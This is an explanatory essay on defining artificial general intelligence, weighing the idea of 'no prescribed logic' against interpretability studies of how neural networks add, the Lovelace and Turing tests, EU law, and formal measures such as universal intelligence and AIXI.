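# Artificial general intelligence as intelligence without a prescribed logic, and whether it can be built

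## What a prescribed logic is, and what narrow and general mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad competence, which people usually compare with a human's. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, which is competent at one task or one family of tasks, such as playing chess or forecasting electricity demand. Researchers have proposed many definitions of AGI but have not settled on one. One popular view is that a narrow system follows a logic that people prescribed for it, while a general one would produce new output without any such logic.

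A prescribed logic, in this sense, is a procedure for doing a task that people worked out and wrote down before the machine ran. This definition is hard to apply to a modern AI system because it is unclear which parts of the system people wrote. The difficulty is easiest to see by comparing two machines that do the same very small task.

### One task, done twice

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can carry out without judgement. Long division is one. A shorter one handles addition modulo 113, which means addition that starts again from 0 on reaching 113, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 112. A hundred plus fifty makes 150, which is 37 more than 113, so the answer is 37. A person who wants a computer to do this writes something like:

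1. Add the two numbers.
2. If the result is 113 or more, subtract 113.
3. Print the result.

Anyone can read those lines and see why they give the right answer for all 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113). The program is a small rule-based system, which means that people wrote the procedure it uses to do the task. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were larger systems of this kind, with hundreds or thousands of rules that programmers got from doctors, chemists and engineers.

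A learned system is a program whose procedure for a task comes from adjusting numbers to fit data or reward. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, built one for this sum. They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, but with one layer instead of dozens. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and this one had a little over 200,000 of them. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 pairs along with the right answers. After each of 40,000 passes through these examples, a standard learning rule adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the error. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marked 100 as larger than 50.

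At first the network only memorised the training examples and did badly on the other 70% of pairs. Then, after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues analysed the trained network and found that it was using trigonometry to compute its answers.

On a dial with 113 marks around its edge, the number 100 is a turn of 100/113 of the circle and the number 50 is a turn of 50/113. Making one turn after the other moves the hand 150/113 of the circle, which is one full circuit plus 37/113. A full circuit brings the hand back to where it started, so the hand ends up pointing at 37 without any step that subtracts 113.

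The network holds a position on the dial as a cosine and a sine, and combines two positions with an identity familiar from school:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The sine has a matching identity. Here w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k sets how many marks the hand moves for each step of 1. The network then scores every candidate answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

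A single dial works badly because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The trained network used five dials at once, with k at 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the right answer, 37, scores 1 on every dial. The wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 on the k = 14 dial but −0.99 on the k = 35 dial. If all five scores are added with equal weight (a simplification), 45 gets about 1.4 and 37 gets 5.

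The evidence that the network works this way is better than the evidence for most claims about the insides of neural networks. Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output and measured the change in error. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the error sharply. Deleting everything except the five *cut* the error by 70%, so the rest seems to have been clutter. Later work has complicated the description without overturning it. Other researchers found that different training settings can yield a "pizza" circuit, which averages the two positions instead of adding the angles as the "clock" circuit does. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm, which narrows down the answer by combining several coarser clues about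 it. The experts agree that the network follows an algorithm, though they can still argue about which one.

### The same thing in large models

The example so far has been a toy. A large language model (LLM) is a learned system that developers first train to predict text, and then usually train further to answer, reason and act. LLMs can also add, though nobody programmed them to.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight model of the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the total at somewhere near 92, and the other finds the last digit using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying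 the one, which is not what they had traced. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) plausibly suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, but had to learn to do them without such a guide. These findings call for some caution, since Lindsey and colleagues report that their tools gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other mid-sized models and found a different method, much closer to the turning dials.

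*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is in some ways more telling, because it concerns mistakes. It had Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, add three ten-digit numbers at a time. In the school method, the carry from one column to the next is a whole number: 0, 1 or 2. Inside this model, the carry behaves like a continuous quantity, such as 0.9 or 1.51, which the model then rounds down. When the true value is close to a whole number, a little internal noise can push it past that number, and the digit comes out wrong by one. A hand-written carrying routine does not fail like that. The model also could not be looking up its answers in a memorised table, which would need around 10^30 entries.

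### Three levels, and two readings of "no prescribed logic"

People can fix what a machine does at three levels: its basic operations, the procedure for the task, and the individual answers. In a learned system, the basic operations are the network's arithmetic and the learning rule that adjusts the weights. A third machine for comparison is a table in which someone has typed the answer to every possible sum.

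| Machine for adding modulo 113 | Basic operations | Procedure for the task | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of 12,769 answers | People wrote them | People wrote it ("find the row, read it off") | People wrote every one |
| Three-line program | People wrote them | People wrote it | Nobody wrote them; they follow from the procedure |
| Trained network | People wrote them | Training produced it | People supplied 30% as examples |

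In the middle row, nobody typed "100 and 50 give 37" into the three-line program, yet the program's logic is fully prescribed. So an answer that nobody wrote down doesn't by itself show that the machine lacks a prescribed logic.

The phrase "no prescribed logic" now has two different meanings. On the *task-level reading*, it means that nobody wrote the procedure by which the system does the task. The trained network meets this definition, as do LLMs when they add and many ordinary systems that filter spam or recognise faces. On the *strict reading*, it means that the system follows no fixed algorithm at any level. The trained network does not meet this definition, because every step of its arithmetic is an exact instruction that people wrote. The same is true of any program on an ordinary digital computer, including chatbots, which often choose their words partly at random but by a rule that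 people wrote. Whether a human brain would meet the strict definition is disputed.

Much of the disagreement about machines and originality comes from switching between these two readings. It goes back to Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to perform. Someone who says the network just follows its programming is right about the arithmetic. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, is also right to describe the network's method for the task as mathematical structure that "no one had taught it".

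Even when nobody wrote the procedure, people still influenced it. Nanda and colleagues chose the task, the examples and the shape of the network. They also chose a learning rule that constantly pulls the weights towards zero, and without this or some similar pressure their networks never switched from memorising to the general method. Prescribed and unprescribed procedures are even harder to separate in LLMs, because their training text contains many written explanations of how to add. The Claude example suggests that a model can learn to recite such a procedure while using another one to get the answer. But a model can also write out the school method column by column and follow it, and then it is hard to call the procedure unprescribed.

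The trained network in the toy example has no prescribed logic at the level of the task, but it is still extremely narrow, because it only adds modulo 113.

### Where "narrow" and "general" came from

The link between generality and the absence of written rules is fairly recent. The founders of AI wanted general intelligence and planned to achieve it by writing the logic down. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, quoted in IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, rested on the conjecture that people could describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Two of the founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, later stated their target as "general intelligent action", by which they meant behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings "in any real situation", within some limits of speed and complexity (quoted in Wang's *On Defining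 Artificial Intelligence*).

Their method, symbolic AI, represented facts as symbols and reasoning as rules for manipulating those symbols. It worked well on logic, algebra and other well-defined problems. Everyday situations were harder because they have more exceptions than anyone can list in advance. The most persistent attempt to solve this problem was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense, starting with at least a million facts and rules of thumb.

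Most of the field turned from general intelligence to domain-specific problems and special-purpose solutions. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction he has kept up to date since, dates this change to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to how hard the original problem had turned out to be. By the end of the century, "AI" mostly meant programs that did one thing, so people who still wanted to build general intelligence needed another name for it.

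Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but this emerged only some years after Legg's suggestion. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already contrasting "narrow AI" with "strong AI", but Goertzel disliked "strong", partly because its natural opposite is "weak", which didn't describe how well the narrow system Deep Blue played chess.

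Wang writes that many in this group saw AGI as simply the original AI with a "G" added. The "G" referred to breadth and did not depend on who wrote the procedure. Wang's list of representative AGI projects includes both Cyc, which people wrote by hand, and ChatGPT, which learned from text. Anyone who defines AGI as intelligence without a prescribed logic is therefore proposing a new definition, and cannot use the term's history to support it.

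### Breadth and skill, principle and practice

Goertzel's complaint about Deep Blue points to a distinction that people often miss, between how many kinds of task a system can handle and how well it handles them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser writes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Musser also reports a complaint from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superhuman intelligence, or a machine with a soul. People who confuse breadth with skill can mistake a calculator's speed for progress towards AGI, or a chatbot's clumsy error for proof that it is narrow. Formal definitions of AGI differ mainly in how much breadth and skill they require. Consciousness is a separate question, because what a system can do does not settle whether it experiences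 anything.

"Can AGI be built?" can also mean two things. Something is *possible in principle* if no law of logic or physics forbids it. It is *feasible in practice* if people could build it with time, data and computing power that they can obtain. The table of sums for three ten-digit numbers is possible in principle but not feasible in practice, because its 10^30 entries would exceed all the storage people have ever made. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, can't be built even in principle because it is uncomputable, which means no computer could run it, however large. An argument that answers one question may not answer the other. The human brain may show that physics permits general intelligence, but its existence doesn't show engineers how to build one. If today's training methods run out of data or money, that counts against those methods without showing that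 AGI is impossible in principle.

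## Defining general intelligence by where the output comes from

The idea that a real intelligence has to originate something is more than a century older than the field of AI. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Worried that readers would exaggerate its powers, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow a chain of mathematical reasoning but could not anticipate a mathematical truth.

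Lovelace knew that the engine could produce something new, though people often read this as a claim that it never could. The same note contains her plan for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up in many branches of mathematics. The plan uses 25 instruction cards, and by running them repeatedly the engine could have gone on to numbers that nobody had calculated. She also suggested inventing arbitrary formulas and running them to get results that people "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little practical use from this. Her point was that people had to work out the procedure first and put it on the cards.

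### Turing's reply

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) agreed that Lovelace had described the machines she knew, but denied that her remark ruled out others. He also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, meaning that with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine. So if any digital machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too.

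He then answered two popular versions of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything "really new". He replied that no one can be certain their own original work did not grow from something they were taught. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought this complaint wrongly assumed that whoever knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. For example, someone can understand all 25 of Lovelace's cards without knowing the hundredth Bernoulli number.

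The reply about surprise is weak on its own, because surprise depends largely on the observer. A three-line adding program can surprise someone who is bad at arithmetic. Turing made a better reply at the end of the paper, where he proposed building a machine with a mind like a child's and then teaching it. The teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it is odd to insist that the machine does only what people know how to order it to do. The small network that learned to add by turning dials is an example, since Nanda and colleagues had to analyze its internal workings to find out what it had learned.

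Turing asked how a learning machine's rules can change if they completely describe how it will react to anything. He answered that the complete rules stay fixed, and that learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. His answer is close to the distinction between the strict and task-level readings of "no prescribed logic". He accepted that a learning machine follows fixed rules at the lowest level, but denied that anyone has to know the procedure it ends up using.

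### The Lovelace Test

Turing's paper is better known for the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. A common complaint is that simple tricks can do well at it. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives the example of a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. The program checked each sentence for key words from a ranked list, and answered one containing "father" with a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

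Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, argued that the structure of Turing's test encourages this kind of trickery. They wanted a test that depends on what the designer knows, and named it after Lovelace. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, breaks it into three conditions. A machine passes if and only if:

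1. It produces some output.
2. It produces the output by a process that it can repeat, and not through a fluke such as a hardware error.
3. Its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

The second condition prevents a broken machine from passing. The third prevents a designer from making a machine pass by forgetting how it works, because someone else with the knowledge the designer had could still explain it. Ordinary surprise doesn't count either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that Bringsjord and his colleagues called Turing's reply to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. They argued that computers mostly surprise us because we are careless or not clever enough, or because the hardware fails.

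Two of the three, Bringsjord and Ferrucci, had already built a program that shows what they meant. The program, Brutus, generated stories about betrayal, which they had written out as a formal rule, as the blog Grand Text Auto (2008) describes. Under the rule, one character has a goal, a second promises to support it, the first believes the promise, and the second secretly plans to thwart the goal. A reader might find the resulting story inventive, but the designers could trace the betrayal to the rule they had written.

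According to Riedl, the main objection is that no machine can ever pass the test. Anyone with the resources to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. The objection also applies to a learning machine, because its designers could work out what data it would have needed to produce that output.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what counts as an explanation. The developers of an LLM can explain all its outputs in the same general way, by describing the training. If that counts, nothing passes the test. A step-by-step account of a particular output is much harder to give, and Lindsey and colleagues' tools usually failed to produce one. If only such an account counts, today's LLMs arguably pass the test with most of what they write, including routine emails.

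The demanding standard also has a problem that more time for the designers would not fix. The network that adds modulo 113 would have passed when it finished training and failed once Nanda and colleagues had worked out its method, even though none of its weights had changed. The test therefore measures what the designers know at least as much as it measures anything about the machine. We don't treat people this way. We would still say that a composer came up with a tune even if neuroscientists could one day explain how she did it.

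The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Bringsjord and his co-authors that origination is much more ordinary than they suppose. People originate something in almost every conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the situation. In that sense the Turing test already checks for origination, and whether a computer can originate anything is still an open question despite their argument.

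### Judging the output instead

Riedl's replacement, Lovelace 2.0, no longer asks whether anyone can explain the machine. It has four conditions:

1. The machine must create a work of a given type, such as a story, a poem or a painting.
2. The work must satisfy a set of constraints, which can be anything a person can express in ordinary language.
3. The evaluator, who chose the type and the constraints, must be satisfied that the work meets them.
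4. A referee must agree that the request is realistic for an average human.

One of Riedl's sample requests is for a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The constraints make it hard to pass by copying an existing work, since nobody is likely to have written that story. The result only has to meet the evaluator's request at a level that an unskilled person could reach.

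The test also gives a score. Each evaluator begins with one constraint and adds another every round until the machine fails, and the score is the average of the rounds at which it fails. If a machine fails at rounds 5, 7 and 9 with three evaluators, its score is 7. Riedl describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, but the formula also counts the failed round, so the score is one higher than that mean. The test has no pass mark, so the score can rank machines but can't establish that one of them is intelligent.

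In 2014 Riedl wrote that no existing story generator could pass Lovelace 2.0, because most needed people to describe the story's world in advance. A 2026 chatbot will write the alien story on request. But Riedl made the test workable by removing the part about origins, so it tests what a system can do. None of the four conditions depends on who wrote the procedure, and a hand-written program that satisfied the evaluators would score as well as a learned one.

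A more recent experiment shows why originality is hard to judge from the output alone. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked 46 Polish participants with a background in cognitive or computer science to tell human pictures from ones made by DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Under some conditions they did no better than chance, and they rated the AI images about as highly as the human ones. Gajewska concludes that AI systems can meet the criteria of creative intelligence, but this is premature. The AI images came from those OpenAI had chosen to post publicly, so people had already picked out the good ones. One of them was a reworking of Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss*. If a judge mistakes it for a human painting, that shows DALL-E 2 can paint convincingly, but much of the picture's originality comes from Klimt.

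### Does it matter how the machine does it?

Block gives the best-known philosophical argument that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even if only one of them were intelligent.

The usual example is Blockhead, a creature that looks like a person but runs on an enormous table containing a programmed response to everything that could happen to it at each stage of its life. This table is a much larger version of the table of 12,769 sums. Block thinks Blockhead has no more intelligence than a toaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as less certain, since Blockhead does at least process information. It adds that the laws of physics seem to rule out a table of that size, so a real machine that converses as well as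 a person must be doing something cleverer than looking up responses.

Block argues that processing matters, but his argument gives no reason to define intelligence by where the output comes from. Prescribed processing may be the wrong kind, but he doesn't show that it is. He imagines meeting Martians whose minds work very differently from ours, as if a different team of engineers had designed them, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He thinks intelligence depends on the character of the processing. Now suppose that training happened to produce exactly the three-line adding program that a person could have written. The two programs would process information identically, so under psychologism either both are intelligent or neither is. The definition by origin would still distinguish them, because a person wrote one and nobody wrote the other.

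### Who does the adapting

A more recent proposal focuses on who changes the procedure when the task changes, rather than who wrote it. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, observes that a typical machine-learning system depends on dozens of choices that people make for it, such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment during training. Engineers call these choices hyperparameters, and people make them again when the task changes. Kriuk argues that a system isn't autonomous if a team of five has to retrain it every quarter, however independent it looks from outside.

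Kriuk's alternative is a stage between narrow and general AI, called artificial adaptive intelligence. A system reaches it, for some range of tasks, to the extent that:

1. It performs about as well on each task as a system that people built for that task.
2. The settings that people choose do not change from task to task.
3. It reconfigures itself according to what it has worked out about the task.

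The third clause excludes a huge model that absorbed every task during training and never changes again. Kriuk also offers a score, the adaptivity index:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose for each new task, h_max is the number for a system tuned entirely by hand, and ρ is performance relative to that hand-tuned system. A system that needs 5 settings where the hand-tuned one needs 50, and performs 95% as well, has an index of (1 − 0.1) × 0.95, or about 0.86. Kriuk admits that the index is crude and that developers could game it by hiding settings inside the system. The index also has no term for the third clause, so a huge fixed model that needed no tuning could score a perfect 1 without being adaptive.

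By this standard, Kriuk rates today's large models as excellent at covering many tasks but weaker at adapting without help, because people still choose the prompts, the documents and the settings for further training. The models also hardly ever change their own structure. For example, a transformer keeps its architecture even when a simple decision tree would suit the problem better.

The complaint about prompts seems too harsh. A new employee also needs someone to explain the job, but the employee still does the adapting. Kriuk also accepts that a model can satisfy the third clause by learning a task from examples in its prompt, which LLMs do routinely.

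Still, the proposal improves on the question of authorship. A spam filter has no prescribed logic at the level of the task, but it stays narrow partly because engineers have to do the thinking whenever the task changes. Kriuk adds that adaptivity isn't generality. A program might tune itself perfectly for one family of equations and be useless for anything else. In Kriuk's scheme, a fully general system would also form its own goals.

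### The line in European law

The European Union has put something like the origin-based distinction into law, though for a different purpose. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies only to software that counts as an "AI system", so lawmakers had to distinguish AI from other software. Their definition requires that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

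The European Commission does not treat that definition as a ban on prescribed logic, although it sounds like one. Its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude ordinary spreadsheets, database filters, and chess programs that search through moves and score positions by hand-written rules. But they include expert systems, whose rules people also wrote, because such systems draw inferences from encoded knowledge. Their example is early programs for medical diagnosis, although a later paragraph mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell them apart. The guidelines also exclude some systems that learn from data, such as one that forecasts a shop's sales from a simple average, because the learning is too basic.

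Lawyers had complained about this while the guidelines were still a draft. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, found no obvious logic behind the examples and argued that the draft repeated and magnified contradictions already in Recital 12. The final examples suggest that the Commission cares at least as much about how sophisticated the inference is as about who wrote the rules.

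The law uses this line to separate AI from ordinary software, not general AI from narrow AI. A spam filter counts as AI, and the Commission gives it as an example of a system that learns. The Act deals with generality through a separate category of "general-purpose" models, which it defines by the range of tasks they can perform.

### Six systems on two readings

The table below applies both readings of "no prescribed logic" to six cases. Deep Blue is the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that received only the rules of a game and learned by playing against itself. The version in the table plays only chess.

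| System | Task-level reading: did nobody write the procedure for the task? | Strict reading: does it follow no fixed algorithm at any level? | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No. Engineers wrote it | No | Narrow |
| Expert system for diagnosis | No. Programmers wrote the rules with doctors' help | No | Narrow |
| Deep Blue | Mostly no. People wrote the search and most of the rules for scoring positions | No | Narrow |
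| AlphaZero, playing only chess | Mostly yes. People wrote the search, but training produced its judgement of positions and moves | No | Narrow |
| LLM of 2026 | Mostly yes, though its training text contains many written procedures | No | Broad |
| Human | Depends on the task: yes for recognising a face, no for long division | Disputed | Broad |

Neither reading separates the broad systems from the narrow ones. On the task-level reading, AlphaZero qualifies, just as the adding network did, so the definition is far too loose. Humans are a problem for the definition too, because they spend years at school learning procedures that someone else wrote down, and an accountant who follows the tax code is still generally intelligent. At most, the definition could require that a system be *able* to work without a prescribed procedure, and AlphaZero can already do that in chess.

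On the strict reading, no computer program qualifies, so AGI on a computer is impossible by definition. A machine could do every job on earth and still not qualify, so we would learn nothing about its abilities from the result. Any definition that requires a kind of novelty no algorithm can produce risks a similar problem. A December 2025 proposal to define AGI by the creation of new functionality may be one such definition.

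Randomness doesn't distinguish brains from computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the world contains genuine chance, engineers can connect a computer to it as easily as nature can connect a brain. Turing thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine, and a machine that tosses coins arguably isn't following a fixed algorithm. But coin tosses seem an unlikely source of originality, and the second condition of the Lovelace Test exists to exclude lucky accidents.

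The strict reading excludes people as well as computers if the brain follows fixed rules, and it may. Turing considered the argument that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person does, and replied that it confuses two kinds of rule. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light, and he agreed that no set of them covers every situation. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, and we can't rule out a complete set of those just because nobody has found one. Fixed rules can be hard to work out from behaviour. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that followed fixed rules to answer any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

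The obvious fix is to add breadth, defining AGI as the ability to do a wide range of tasks without a prescribed logic for each. On the task-level reading, this definition classifies all six cases sensibly. But breadth alone classifies them the same way, so it's unclear what the requirement of no prescribed logic adds.

A broad but entirely hand-written machine would test whether the condition on where output comes from adds anything to the definition. Turing estimated the work involved in building one. He guessed that a billion binary digits would be enough to play the imitation game well, and he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He proposed teaching a child machine because he wanted a faster method. Suppose the sixty had succeeded, and their machine could also learn a new job as readily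 as a person. Under the definition, it isn't AGI if every procedure it uses, including those for learning, was in their original code. Almost anyone who met the machine would disagree, as would the founders of AI, who were trying to build such a machine.

### Credit

The best defence of the definition is that people who use it are asking who deserves the credit for a result. Engineers get the credit when a calculator multiplies two long numbers, because they solved multiplication before the machine ran. A student who proves something the teacher couldn't gets the credit for the proof, even though the teacher supplied most of what the student knows. Bringsjord has this in mind when he argues that a machine that fools people may show only "superior cunning in the creators", as Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) puts it. By the same reasoning, Bringsjord and Ferrucci deserve the credit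 for Brutus's plots.

The origin of a machine's output is useful evidence about its generality, even though it doesn't define generality. If engineers worked out the method in advance, the machine's success is evidence about the engineers and gives little reason to expect success on a task they didn't foresee. There is at least some reason to think that a machine that found the method itself could find another. This also explains why people care whether a machine that proves a theorem found the argument or took it from its training data.

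Credit can also come in degrees, so we don't have to choose between the two readings. We can compare what people supplied with what the system produced. AlphaZero deserves more credit for its moves than Deep Blue does, because its makers supplied very little chess knowledge while Deep Blue's makers supplied most of what it used, although both systems run on fixed algorithms. LLMs are harder to judge because the developers, the user who wrote the prompt, and the millions of people who wrote the training text all have a claim to credit. People also learn from teachers and books, as Turing pointed out, and we still give them credit for what they add.

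But deserving credit for one result doesn't make a system general, because generality concerns a range of tasks. AlphaZero may deserve nearly all the credit for a brilliant chess move, but the version that plays chess can't play draughts.

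## Defining general intelligence by what the system can do, and the objection that nothing is general

AlphaZero's chess program is narrow because of what it can't do, regardless of who deserves credit for its moves. Most definitions of general intelligence likewise concern the range of tasks a system can handle and how well it handles them, and nearly all ignore who wrote the procedure. They disagree on most other points, including which tasks count, whether the system must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them, and whom to compare it with.

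### A formula for general intelligence

The most abstract of these definitions is a mathematical formula for the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and Hutter (2007) took this ability to be the common core of ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists.

In their setup an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. Almost any task fits this pattern. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar when it is right. The agent's score is:

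Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
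- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments count for more, partly because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all have the same weight. The other reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with an intelligence test question about what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58, which counts as wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

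Suppose the sum covers just two environments, chess and a game with two buttons that rewards the player for pressing a different button from last time. Suppose also that the shortest program for the button game is 2 bits long and the shortest for chess is 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A chess program that always presses the same button scores 0 in the button game and 1 at chess. A simple learner scores 0.8 in the button game and 0.1 at chess.

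- Chess program: (1/4 × 0) + (1/32 × 1) = 0.031
- Simple learner: (1/4 × 0.8) + (1/32 × 0.1) = 0.203

The learner scores more than six times as high. A real description of chess would take far more than 5 bits, so skill at chess alone would count for even less. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because that program can pick up simple patterns almost anywhere. They say they don't know how well a human would do. Much of the brain specialises in processing sight and sound, and they suspect that some learning algorithms might not be far behind us.

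### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score. This is AIXI, and on every turn it does the following:

1. It considers every program that might be generating its surroundings.
2. It discards the programs that would have produced something different from what it has seen so far.
3. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
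4. For every possible plan, it works out the average future reward across those programs, using the weights.
5. It takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens, and starts again.

AIXI has the best average but doesn't win everywhere. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Whoever answers yes gets the note. An intelligent player soon says yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player too dim to see the pattern might say no by luck and survive. AIXI would presumably die in this game, but it would do better than the dim player in most of the simpler ones.

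No computer can run AIXI, because it needs the results of every possible program, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will ever finish. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, therefore designed a limited version that considers only programs up to a length l, each with a time limit t. A computer could run this version in principle, but the computing time grows roughly as t × 2^l. With programs of up to 1,000 bits, about as long as 125 typed characters, 2^l is around 10^301, which makes the limited version far too slow to use in practice.

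Hutter mainly wanted to define the problem. He points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not by itself produce a program that can drive a car, because nobody has stated precisely what counts as driving well.

AIXI is as general as the formula allows, yet its behaviour is completely prescribed. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes the whole agent in a one-line equation. The equation contains nothing about chess, driving or language, so on the task-level reading AIXI has no prescribed logic for any of them and would have to work each one out. But the equation is itself a fixed rule that a person wrote, so generality, at least as the formula measures it, doesn't require the absence of a prescribed logic.

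Someone who prefers the strict reading could answer that AIXI isn't an algorithm, since no computer can run it, so the most general agent does escape algorithms. This is a fair point about AIXI, but it makes no practical difference. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that agents which ordinary computers can run come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The proof uses an agent that follows a table of AIXI's actions for, say, the first million steps. After that the agent can do anything, because too little reward is left to matter.

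That table resembles Blockhead, the imaginary creature that looks up everything it says. Anyone who thinks Blockhead unintelligent will dislike a definition under which a long enough list of stored moves is almost as intelligent as anything can be. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. If an agent performs well in a wide range of environments, its internal workings don't matter to them.

### Definitions that someone could apply

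Other well-known definitions focus on things people do or care about instead of trying to cover every possible environment. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort these definitions partly by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them.

The AI researcher François Chollet gave the best-known definition based on learning in 2019. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" across some range of tasks. This efficiency depends on what the system started with (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the new tasks differ from the practice. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but the first is far more intelligent by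 Chollet's definition. A third program, programmed with a winning strategy, would count as having very little intelligence because it started with nearly everything it needed.

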